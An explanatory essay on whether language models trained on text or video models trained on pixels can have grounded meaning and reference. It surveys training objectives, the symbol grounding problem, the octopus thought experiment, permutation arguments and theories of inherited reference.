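# Whether training on text or on video gives AI models grounded meaning

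## What the question asks and how the models are trained

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, grounding is whatever connects a system's words or internal states to the things they are about. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the old problem of explaining this connection a name, the symbol grounding problem, and two kinds of neural network have since made it a practical question. Language models learn from text, whose writers had already sorted the world into categories such as cups, chairs and promises. Video models learn from recordings, which don't come divided into such categories. The dispute is about whether training on each kind of data can make anything inside the network be about the world, and whether it can give the network concepts like human ones.

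A text-only language model is a network trained only to predict text. It receives the word "cup" as a token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary, identified by a number that doesn't encode a cup's shape. It also receives the text around the word, such as sentences about people drinking tea from cups, cups chipping, recipes that call for two cups of something, and football teams lifting a cup. From enough sentences like these, the network can learn that a cup is smaller than a bucket and that "mug" can usually replace "cup", though it never encounters an actual cup.

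A vision-only model is trained on images or video with no captions, labels or other language, which is almost the reverse of what a text-only model receives. Its data are grids of coloured pixels. In a clip of a cup spilling, a white curved patch tips over on a brown flat one and something dark comes out. The data don't mark where the cup ends and the table begins, group the white cup with a blue one in the next clip, or include the word "cup". If the model ends up treating cups alike, it's because doing so helped with the training exercise its developers set. The details of that exercise therefore matter, and four exercises cover most of the models in this debate.

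### Four training objectives

An objective is a formula that scores a network's performance on an example with a single number, called the loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the loss.

Next-token prediction is how language models learn. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the steps. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the vectors so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then compares that forecast with the token that did come next, and makes the right one more probable in that context. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, write the loss as

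$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the token in position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Suppose the text runs "she poured the tea into a" and the next token is "cup". A network that gave "cup" a probability of 0.2 incurs a loss of 1.61; one that gave it 0.8 incurs 0.22. Words that turn up in similar surroundings end up with nearby vectors, because similar forecasts serve for both.

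Pixel or frame prediction now usually works by adding noise and learning to remove it. The developer takes a clean frame $z_0$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$, and trains the network to find the way back:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0, \qquad L = \lVert v(z_t, t, c) - (z_0 - \epsilon)\rVert^2$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $t=1$ it is the clean frame. The network's output $v$ estimates the difference between the frame and the noise, and the frame can be computed from that difference and the mixture. Tong and colleagues use this version, called flow matching. Older diffusion models work on the same principle but predict the noise itself. The context $c$ is any other input the network receives. For plain frame prediction, $c$ holds the earlier frames. For a text-to-video generator, it also holds a caption. The formula is the same in both cases, but only the plain frame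 predictor learns from video alone.

Large generators mostly run this procedure on compressed "latents" rather than raw pixels. The latents come from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a clip and then rebuild it. Because the latents must keep enough information to rebuild the picture, the loss still covers the picture's visible detail, and such models belong under pixel prediction despite the name "latents".

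Latent prediction, in the sense that matters for this debate, drops the requirement to rebuild anything. The main example is V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and remove some of them. An encoder $E$ turns the surviving blocks, $x$, into vectors. A predictor $P$ receives those vectors, plus markers $\Delta$ for the positions of the missing blocks, and estimates the vectors that belong there. The right answers come from a second encoder $\bar{E}$, a slowly moving average of the first, which processes the whole clip $y$:

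$$L = \lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)\rVert_1$$

The loss covers only the missing blocks, and training holds the target fixed while it adjusts $E$ and $P$. Without such precautions, the networks could produce the same vector for every clip and score perfectly without learning anything. Assran and colleagues argue that pixel-level prediction emphasises unpredictable detail, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, whereas a learned representation can keep the path of a moving object and omit the leaves. In the cup example, the hope is that the representation keeps the tilt and the fall but omits the speckle of the glaze.

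DINOv2, Meta's model for still images, is closely related. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) train a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network, which is a running average of the student. Each network receives a different crop of the same picture, and the loss is $-\sum p_{\text{teacher}} \log p_{\text{student}}$. A second term does the same for patches hidden only from the student. This training rewards a network for producing the same output for two views of one scene.

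Caption matching brings words back in. It trains language-supervised encoders, vision networks such as CLIP and SigLIP that learn by pairing images with their captions. For SigLIP, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, take a batch of $n$ images and their $n$ captions. One network turns each image into a vector $x_i$ of length one, another does the same for each caption, $y_j$, and the loss runs over every combination:

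$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, $\sigma$ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, and $t$ and $b$ are a scale and an offset that the network learns. The loss falls when the vectors in true pairs point the same way and those in other pairs do not. A batch of 32,000 pairs, roughly the size that Zhai and colleagues recommend, makes about a billion combinations. If two photographs of cups land in the same batch, each one's caption counts as a wrong answer for the other, and Zhai and colleagues concede that treating every other pairing as wrong is a noisy assumption. The method works well enough, but it steers the image encoder towards the distinctions people bother to write down. Oquab and colleagues criticise the whole method for this, because captions only approximate what is in an image,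 so some of the detail may never surface.

### What "meaning" and "grounding" run together

Asking whether a model knows what "cup" means could mean asking about any of four things. The first is reference, which is whether some state of the model is about cups or people merely read it that way. The second is conceptual role, the part of meaning that lies in relations to other words or states. Here the question is whether the state for "cup" has the right relations to those for "saucer", "handle" and "spill". The third is whether the model has human-like concepts, so that it counts a paper cup as a cup but not a vase. The fourth is competent use, which includes answering questions about cups, captioning a picture of one, or predicting what happens when somebody pushes one off a table.

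A model can have some of the four without the others. For example, a network might track and predict the motion of every cup in a video but group the cups by how they reflect light, which would be competence without human-like concepts. Critics of text-only models typically accept that these models have a good deal of conceptual role but deny that they have reference.

"Grounding" is no tidier. Coelho Mollo and Millière find five senses of it in the literature:

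- Referential grounding ties a representation to a thing in the world, as the word "Paris", or a map of Paris, is tied to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding ties a concept to sensory and motor representations in the same system: "football" to the movement of kicking, the look of the pitch, the sound of the ball.
- Relational grounding ties words to other words. A learner who accepts that bachelors are unmarried males has grounded "bachelor" in "unmarried" and "male".
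- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure they have understood each other, for instance when one asks the other to repeat a garbled remark.
- Epistemic grounding ties language to a store of facts. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, looked up a patient's symptoms in its medical rules.

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world outside the system. The other senses of grounding connect one representation to another, which leaves open how any of them came to be about anything. Relational grounding has a further problem, because indefinitely many networks of words are coherent and coherence alone cannot pick out the one that fits the actual world. The argument also applies to sensorimotor grounding, even though a camera image is partly caused by the cup in front of the lens and a dictionary definition has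 no such tie to any particular cup. On their scheme, that causal tie already counts towards reference, and the sensory format adds nothing to it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this point with a thought experiment in which implants, fitted to millions of people at birth, record everything each person perceives and every movement they make, including speech. A network is then trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want, but like a language model, it would still be predicting records of other people's interactions with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the recordings contain far more information than text about how the world is structured, but they treat this as a difference of degree. On their account, whether an internal state refers to something depends on causal and historical relations,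 including what training selected that state to do. If this account is right, switching from text to video supplies more information but doesn't settle whether any of the model's states refer.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define grounding differently, as giving symbols consistent, causal values based on referents in some reality outside the symbols. They accept a digital environment as that reality, so a software agent that edits files and browses the web could count as grounded without a camera. The claim that "models need grounding" can therefore be true under one of these definitions and false under another.

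Some experiments test what information a model's internal states carry, and others test whether the model uses that information. For the first kind, researchers often train a probe, which is a small classifier, on the model's internal activations. Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a four-layer probe on its output. The probe scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a set of clips in which the motion decides the category, so the encoder's states carry plenty of information about motion. However, the category labels came from people and reached the system through the probe, so the score does not show that the encoder had already divided actions up in that way. Carrying information is also not enough for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of smoke, which carries information about fire but does not represent anything until some system uses it as a sign.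 Experiments that alter an internal state and check whether the output changes accordingly come closer to showing that the model uses the information.

Representational alignment is the degree to which two models place the same items in the same pattern of similarities. Studies of it give evidence about conceptual role, and about human-like concepts when they compare a model with people's judgements. Behavioural tests measure competent use. No experiment measures reference directly. Judging whether a model's state refers to something requires a theory of what makes a state about something, and the facts about how the model came to have that state. This is one reason to be exact about training data.

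### Where language enters the training

The important distinction among "video models" is between vision-only models and captioned ones, which are generators trained on clips paired with text descriptions. CogVideoX, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, is a captioned model. Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *CogVideoX*, used about 35 million clips of around six seconds each, plus 2 billion images. Most web video has no usable description, so they generated one for every clip. One model wrote a short caption, a second described individual frames, and GPT-4 merged the descriptions. A fine-tuned Llama 2 later took over the merging to save time. The generator receives the caption, encoded by the language model T5, in the same sequence as the video it has to denoise. The captions therefore come from systems that were themselves trained on human text.

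Google took a similar approach with Veo. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) lists captions at different levels of detail, produced with several Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the newer Veo 3.1 Lite as built on Veo 3.

Chat assistants have also moved away from text-only training. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière counted GPT-4 among the models trained on images as well as text. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, a May 2026 system that makes and edits video in conversation, lists text, images, audio and video as training data, with captions on the audio and video. Such a system's abilities with cups are therefore poor evidence of what text alone can teach. To test that, experimenters need a model trained only on text, like the baseline that Tong and colleagues trained on 520 billion tokens.

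| System | Training data | Objective | Language in the training signal | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only language model (research baseline) | 520 billion tokens of web text | Next-token prediction | All of it | Tong and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | Agreement between views of one image; masked patches | None | Oquab and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video; 1 million images | Latent prediction | None in pretraining | Assran and colleagues |
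| SigLIP | English image–text pairs from the web | Caption matching | One half of every pair | Zhai and colleagues |
| CogVideoX | About 35 million clips; 2 billion images | Denoising of compressed frames | A machine-written caption for every clip | Yang and colleagues |
| Veo 3 | Video, audio, images | Denoising of compressed video and audio | Captions written with Gemini models | Google |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Text, images, audio, video | Not disclosed | Text, plus captions on audio and video | Google DeepMind |

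The two entries of "none" need a qualification, because people's categories also affect which pictures get into the data. Oquab and colleagues gathered 1.2 billion web images and kept those that resembled pictures in curated collections such as ImageNet-22k, which its makers had organised by category. They matched the images by visual likeness, without using text. Still, if ImageNet's makers chose to include cups, that choice made cups more common in DINOv2's training data. Similarly, for V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source, a YouTube collection, for scenes that resembled four datasets of human activity. In a test on a smaller model, the filter raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. By their sampling weights, almost half of V-JEPA 2's training samples come from ImageNet, Kinetics and Something-Something v2, all of which researchers also use as labelled classification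 tests. The claim that "nobody has sorted the data" is therefore true of the training signal, which includes no labels or category boundaries, but only roughly true of how the data were selected.

In other studies, the language in a video model's training is easier to miss. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared a video generator with a language model of similar size on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The generator received the puzzles as pictures and the language model received them as text. After light fine-tuning, the generator solved 16.75% and the language model 8%, a difference the researchers attribute to video pretraining. But the generator, CogVideoX1.5, is a text-to-video model, so its pretraining included captions. The researchers gave it the same neutral text input throughout fine-tuning and testing, which removed captions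 from those stages but not from pretraining. The advantage may well come from the video, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the video from that of the captions.

Tong and colleagues trained one network on text and what they call raw video, meaning video without text annotations. By default, each frame first passes through a frozen copy of SigLIP 2, an image encoder that was itself trained with text. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports training on a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts (the descriptions that web pages attach to pictures) in 109 languages. Tong and colleagues also tried DINOv2 and plain pixels as the visual input, so the method does not require an encoder trained with text.

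Even V-JEPA 2, the closest to vision-only of the large video models here, has some scores that depend on a language model. It scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, after Assran and colleagues had joined its encoder to a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained the combination to answer questions. The encoder supplies information about what the pictures contain, and the language model supplies the words, including "cup".

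## The case that text alone cannot give meaning

The oldest argument in this debate is about computer programs in general, not just those trained on text. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, in a room with Chinese books and a set of rules for using them. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a Chinese speaker would accept. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols isn't enough for understanding, so running a computer program, which is a set of such rules, isn't enough either.

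The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books, do everything in his head, and still not know what the symbols meant. Ma and Narayanan think the problem is that the man can't act on the world and see what happens, and that a program that could do so would escape it. Whoever is right, the room is not an argument against text in particular. A program trained on video, such as V-JEPA 2, also follows rules for handling numbers, so if Searle's conclusion holds for a language model, it holds for that program too.

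Harnad's symbol grounding problem is closer to the question of what a learner can get from its data. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word she looks up is defined by other Chinese words, so she never reaches anything except more symbols. If she already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible. People have deciphered ancient scripts this way, helped by knowing a language and the kinds of things people write about. Harnad thought the task was hopeless if Chinese had to be her first language. He proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the learner's ability to recognise things by their sensory appearance, and building the other symbols from those.

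Harnad's point doesn't depend on the amount of text. It applies to a dictionary, which is a very thin sample of a language, and also to a web corpus, which adds recipes, quarrels and repair manuals. The decipherer succeeds because she can match the structure of an unknown text to a structure she already has, and a text-only model has no such structure when training starts.

### The octopus on the cable

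Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this worry into an argument about language models. It goes roughly like this:

1. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands.
2. Meaning is a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, which pairs each expression $e$ with the communicative intents $i$ that people can use it to evoke. These intents are about something outside language. To understand $e$ is to get from $e$ to $i$.
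3. The training data of a language model consist only of form.
4. Form without any access to intents has too little signal for a learner to work out which $e$ goes with which $i$.
5. So a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

They say that conventional meaning, which stays constant across all of an expression's uses, must also connect with something outside language, for instance through a way of testing whether sentences are true.

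The case depends mostly on the claim that form has too little signal, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict B's replies accurately. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself, and he handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that and A accepts it. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, it produced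 "You're not going to get away with this!"

This now looks poor as a prediction about behaviour. Current chat assistants can give sensible advice about bears, and Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 experiment in which language models passed a Turing test. These systems don't test the claim directly, since Bender and Koller restricted it to systems trained only on form, and chat assistants have also learned from human ratings and often from images. But O had much poorer material to learn from than any language model, since he only overheard two people chatting, whereas a web corpus includes survival guides.

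The other claim in the story is that O doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, however good his answers are, so better behaviour can't refute it. Bender and Koller suggested that if translation systems trained on unpaired texts in two languages became as accurate as ordinary ones, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. This is consistent, but it leaves the claim about reference resting on definitions and thought experiments. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Philosophy of understanding*, thought that wasn't enough. They didn't find it obvious that models of this kind could ever understand language, but they knew of no definitive reason why not, and they said scepticism about future models might be premature.

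### Swapping what the words refer to

A more exact argument supports the claim about reference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made arguments of this kind famous. To fix what words refer to, the relations among them would have to rule out all but one assignment of words to things. A very small example shows that they don't. Suppose a world contains one bear and one cup, and the corpus consists of three true sentences: "The bear growls", "The cup holds tea" and "The bear sniffs the cup". We can now reinterpret the words.

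| Word | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "bear" | the bear | the cup |
| "cup" | the cup | the bear |
| "growls" | growls | holds tea |
| "holds tea" | holds tea | growls |
| "sniffs" | sniffs | is sniffed by |

On the swapped reading, "The bear growls" means that the cup holds tea, and "The cup holds tea" means that the bear growls. "The bear sniffs the cup" means that the cup is sniffed by the bear. All three sentences are still true, and false sentences are still false. For example, "The cup growls" now means that the bear holds tea, which is false.

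The trick works for any number of things. Let $I$ be the ordinary interpretation and $\pi$ any reshuffling of the things in the world. Under the new interpretation $I'$, a name $n$ refers to $\pi(I(n))$, and a relation $R$ holds between $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(b)$ exactly when it used to hold between $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\big(I'(n), I'(m)\big) \in I'(R) \iff \big(I(n), I(m)\big) \in I(R)$$

so every sentence built from such names and relations keeps its truth value, and the text doesn't change by a single character.

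Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, apply this point to language models. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but a very different interpretation. They argue that if this community's text had the same statistics as English text, training would plausibly produce the same weights, and the model would give the same outputs. This seems right, because the next-token loss depends only on the tokens.

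This argument proves less than it may seem to. The swap only works if other words change meaning to compensate. If a community called bears "cups" but changed no other words, it would write about cups hibernating in caves, and a model trained on its text would differ from one trained on ours. So text carries a lot of information about how the world is structured. In a real corpus, the swap would also require contrived meanings for thousands of verbs and adjectives, and a learner with some independent knowledge of the world could reject most of them as unnatural. For this reason, some researchers hope to match words to percepts by structure alone.

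The argument also covers only relations among words. It shows that these relations don't fix what words refer to, so something else must if words refer at all. For human speakers, one obvious candidate is causal history, since the English use of "bear" goes back to encounters with bears. The swap doesn't show that a model's states lack such a history, and theories that text passes on reference start from that possibility. The same problem arises for people, since a complete wiring diagram of a person's brain that left out everything outside the skull would allow the same swap.

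### What an ideal reader could recover

Even if text can't settle which thing a word refers to, it might reveal how meanings relate to one another. Bender and Koller discuss a similar objection to their argument that an imagined model, trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub with no compiler and no sample outputs, couldn't learn to execute a program. The objection is that public code includes unit tests, in which programmers write down what a piece of code should return. They accept that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

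In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could get from tests such as `assert x == 3`. This line is evidence that `x` and `3` have the same value, provided that programmers mostly write assertions that pass. The English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" gives similar evidence. Merrill and colleagues idealise this evidence as an oracle that the learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and that always answers correctly. The learner must then represent every expression so that a second procedure, without the oracle, can always decide whether two expressions have the same value in a context.

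They prove that this is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property they call strong transparency, which simple arithmetic has. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one the oracle marks as equal to the target, and uses that string's position in the list as the target's representation. "2+2" and "4" get the same number because the search stops at the same string for both.

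The method breaks down once an expression's value can vary with context, as it does for variables and pronouns. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages, each with its own hidden number $m$, which may be infinite. Every program in a language sets a number $n$ and defines a function that returns whether $n < m$. The learner has to determine when this function is equivalent to "True". If it has asked about values of $n$ up to 1,000 and the function matched "True" every time, $m$ could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the function would return "False" at $n = 1{,}001$. However many questions the learner asks, some finite $m$ fits all the answers as well as infinity does.

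This result depends on requiring perfect performance over infinitely many contexts. If $n$ has an upper limit, a binary search finds what the learner needs in about $\log n$ questions. The result also has less to do with grounding than the title suggests, because a learner that could run the programs and watch what they print would receive the same yes-or-no answers and face the same doubt about $m$. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar limit there, since a word like "that" can depend on circumstances outside the text. The positive theorem is also limited, because the learner recovers only that "2+2" and "4" share a value, not which value it is. The learner's representations would stay the same if the values were reshuffled.

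Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more hopeful result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of situations in which it is true, so one sentence entails another when its set lies inside the other's. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". They asked whether the probabilities of texts alone could reveal such entailments.

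In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy) = p(xx)$, which means that a speaker who has just said $x$ is as likely to say $y$ as to repeat $x$. Everyone who says that John has at least two cats also believes that he has at least one, so both sentences are equally available. The equality fails in the other direction, because some of the people who say "at least one" think he has exactly one. Real people don't talk like this, so Merrill and colleagues also model "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative but brief. For them the test becomes

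$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where $\$$ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping there. If $x$ entails $y$, adding $y$ gives the listener nothing new, so it is exactly as pointless as saying $y$ twice.

This result is consistent with the 2021 theorem, because the theorem limits a learner to finitely many questions, while an ideal language model has the exact probability of every text. Having exact probabilities is a strong assumption. Merrill and colleagues estimate that approximating the test from raw frequencies would take about $10^{10}$ four-word sentences, which is around the size of GPT-3's training data. With ten-word sentences, it would take about $10^{17}$, or ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of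 the time did this well enough for rare text.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried a similar test on real models. It detected entailment well above chance across many datasets and models, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted, because the original derivation hadn't properly allowed for how redundant human writing is. This is decent evidence that next-token prediction picks up traces of entailment, though the researchers needed known entailments to find out which way to read the test. Even a perfect version of the test wouldn't establish reference. One sentence entails another when every situation that makes the first true also makes the second true, and this relation still holds if the situations are consistently swapped for one another. A model could therefore learn conceptual role this way, but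 not which situations the sentences describe.

### The argument from missing intentions

Entailment belongs to what sentences mean in general. Bender and Koller defined meaning by what a speaker intends, which is often harder to recover from the words. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means that somebody should bring him one. They split a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning $M$, given the utterance $U$, into two parts:

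$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part remains even when the listener knows the context $C$, while knowing the context would remove the second. Together they limit how often any decoder can recover the speaker's meaning from the utterance, however much text it was trained on.

One of their tests used 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can infer. The theoretical ceiling on accuracy in identifying the pronoun was about 93%. A simple rule, which used the pronoun if it was there and "I" if it wasn't, reached 85%, and none of six models did considerably better. Three of the six had been trained on images as well as text, but this didn't help because at test time they too received only the line of dialogue. A person given only that line would face the same ceiling. The theorem therefore concerns interpreting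 isolated utterances. It applies less to learning from corpora than the title implies, because Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and corpora contain plenty of that.

Hattangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that a string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions, and that language models have no intentions of the right kind. In their leading example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is the sporting kind, and everyone around her assumes that this is what she means. Hattangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false, and they conclude that her intention settles what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many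 possible languages, and only a speaker's attitudes connect it with one of them. On their view, when a model's output seems meaningful, readers are supplying the meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence.

Some philosophers reject the requirement of intentions and hold that a model's words keep the reference they have in the community that wrote the training text. The case against models having intentions can also be answered directly. Hattangadi and Schoubye point out that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket. That is true of the vector that enters the network, but in a transformer, later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the vector for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about wickets. Hattangadi and Schoubye also argue that a system trained to predict tokens could at most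 have beliefs and intentions about tokens, but the training objective doesn't by itself limit what the network represents in order to predict them.

Whether a language model has the intentions that Hattangadi and Schoubye require is an empirical question by their own standard. They accept implicit intentions as well as conscious plans, and they explain implicit intentions in terms of internal units that correspond to things, vary systematically with those things, and explain what the speaker says. Experimenters can look for such units in a language model and alter them to see whether its output changes. Hattangadi and Schoubye would probably reply that any units found could still be interpreted in many ways. They make this point about logic, where a circuit can follow the rules for "and" with high and low voltages in place of true and false. If the labels on the voltages are swapped, the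 same circuit computes "or". This reply repeats the permutation argument, which isn't specific to text.

### The same argument with pixels

The permutation argument doesn't show that language models need cameras, because it also applies to vision-only models. They too receive only numbers, which many different worlds could have produced. A doll's-house cup filmed from close up makes the same picture as a full-sized cup filmed from further away. In a video of the cup falling, the small one would reach the floor too soon, which would reveal its size to anyone who knows the strength of gravity, but a miniature world with suitably weaker gravity would yield identical frames. As with the bear and the cup, the alternative needs compensating changes elsewhere, and these make no difference to the training loss. Hattangadi and Schoubye remark that a transformer cannot detect whether its vectors encode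 language, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. They use this against language models, but it applies equally to vectors that encode patches of video.

Bender and Koller don't claim that pictures alone would solve the problem. In one of their thought experiments, a language model also trains on a very large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting them to the text. They argue that it still couldn't say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They also cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, even though it combines pictures with words. On their account, children need to share attention with another person to learn a language. A vision-only model is even further from meaning as they define it, because it has no expressions to pair with anyone's intents.

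Pixels differ from words in an important way, because a cup helps cause its own image, whereas the word "cup" is linked to cups by convention. A video therefore probably has fewer natural reinterpretations, and its causal route back to the cup is shorter. But these points rely on causation and natural structure, which the permutation argument leaves out. A critic who holds that causation determines what a video model's states are about needs to explain why it can't do the same for a language model, since cups also affect text, by a longer route through the eyes and hands of writers.

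## The case that models inherit meaning from human text

If the relations among words can't determine what the words refer to, something outside those relations must, and the words' history is a good candidate. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they were usually writing about something. Inherited semantics is the claim that a model's words or internal states have meaning because that text already had it. Its defenders disagree about how the model inherits this meaning. Some appeal to the history of each word, and some compare the model to a library. Others look at how the model's internal states relate to one another, or at what training selected those states to do. A model could have inherited meaning under one of these proposals but not under the others.

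### A chain of speakers

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to things they know next to nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply their arguments to language models. Suppose Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-line article which wrongly says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke repeats the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though Gödel is the person who fits what Luke believes. So Luke's beliefs can't be what ties the name to Peano. On Kripke's account, the name refers to Peano through a chain of use. Somebody once gave him the name, others learned it from them, and it reached Luke through the article.

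Putnam made a similar point about kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and calls it a beech has still made a mistake, so his word "beech" refers to beeches. It does so partly because of the word's history and partly because he defers to people who know trees. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

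Suppose a language model trains on the line that Luke read and generates the same false sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that its "Peano" may refer to Peano just as Luke's does. They agree that form underdetermines reference, but they argue that the training text also has a history, which fixes the reference whether or not the learner can detect it. This has a slightly strange consequence for the swapped bear and cup. If another community used "bear" for cups but wrote text identical to ours, its model could be identical to ours, yet that model's "bear" would refer to cups. But anyone who accepts the Twin Earth example already accepts that two speakers can have the same beliefs and refer to different things.

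On this view, whether a model's word refers to a thing depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the word goes back to that thing. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle whether models do belong. To show that isolation alone doesn't rule out reference, they imagine Izzy, who lives from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. Izzy learns to use the screen competently, and most people would probably say that he refers to Peano when he writes the name. The example is persuasive about isolation, but Izzy has a human brain, and a critic can say that this gives him exactly what a model lacks.

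Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack an intention to defer to other speakers. They allow that people can borrow a word's reference without knowing what it is. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and doesn't know which kind, she can still report that someone said so, and her report means whatever the original speaker meant. But, following Kripke, they hold that a borrower must intend to use the word as the lender did. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor, even though he got it from other speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and think any such intention must require very little, since small children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities. They leave open whether models have it.

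The aardvark example does show that picking up a name from other people isn't enough. It's less clear that every successful borrower needs an intention, because the aardvark's owner also gave the name a new use. A model that keeps producing "Napoleon" in sentences about Waterloo and Elba hasn't done that.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that a model's words can refer, which requires little knowledge of what they refer to. Luke refers to Peano but couldn't tell him from Gödel, and a model's "cup" could likewise refer to cups even if most of what the model produced about them was false. Mandelkern and Linzen ask about the words a model produces and explicitly set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, so their argument doesn't cover the model's internal states.

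### Copies and new names

A photocopy of a page about Peano is also about Peano, even though the photocopier doesn't belong to a speech community. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald discussed such machines in their 2024 paper "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" A library contains meaningful text but doesn't mean anything by it. The text has derivative meaning, which comes from the people who wrote the originals.

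Much of what a language model produces is sentences nobody has written before, so the library view has to explain how new arrangements of old words get their meaning. Lederman and Mahowald's answer, as Mandelkern and Linzen summarise it, is that the words refer because models are causally sensitive to the intelligibility of their training data. Roughly, if the web had been full of gibberish, a model trained on it would have produced gibberish too. The model's sentences about cups make sense because people's sentences about cups did. On this account, the model doesn't need to belong to a community or intend to defer to one, so the aardvark example doesn't count against it.

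A name that the model makes up is harder to explain. Suppose a woman describes the chipped blue cup in her kitchen to a chatbot and asks what to call it. The chatbot suggests "Sir Chipsworth" and adds that Sir Chipsworth shouldn't go in the dishwasher. If the name refers to her cup, it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, because nobody there used the name for that cup.

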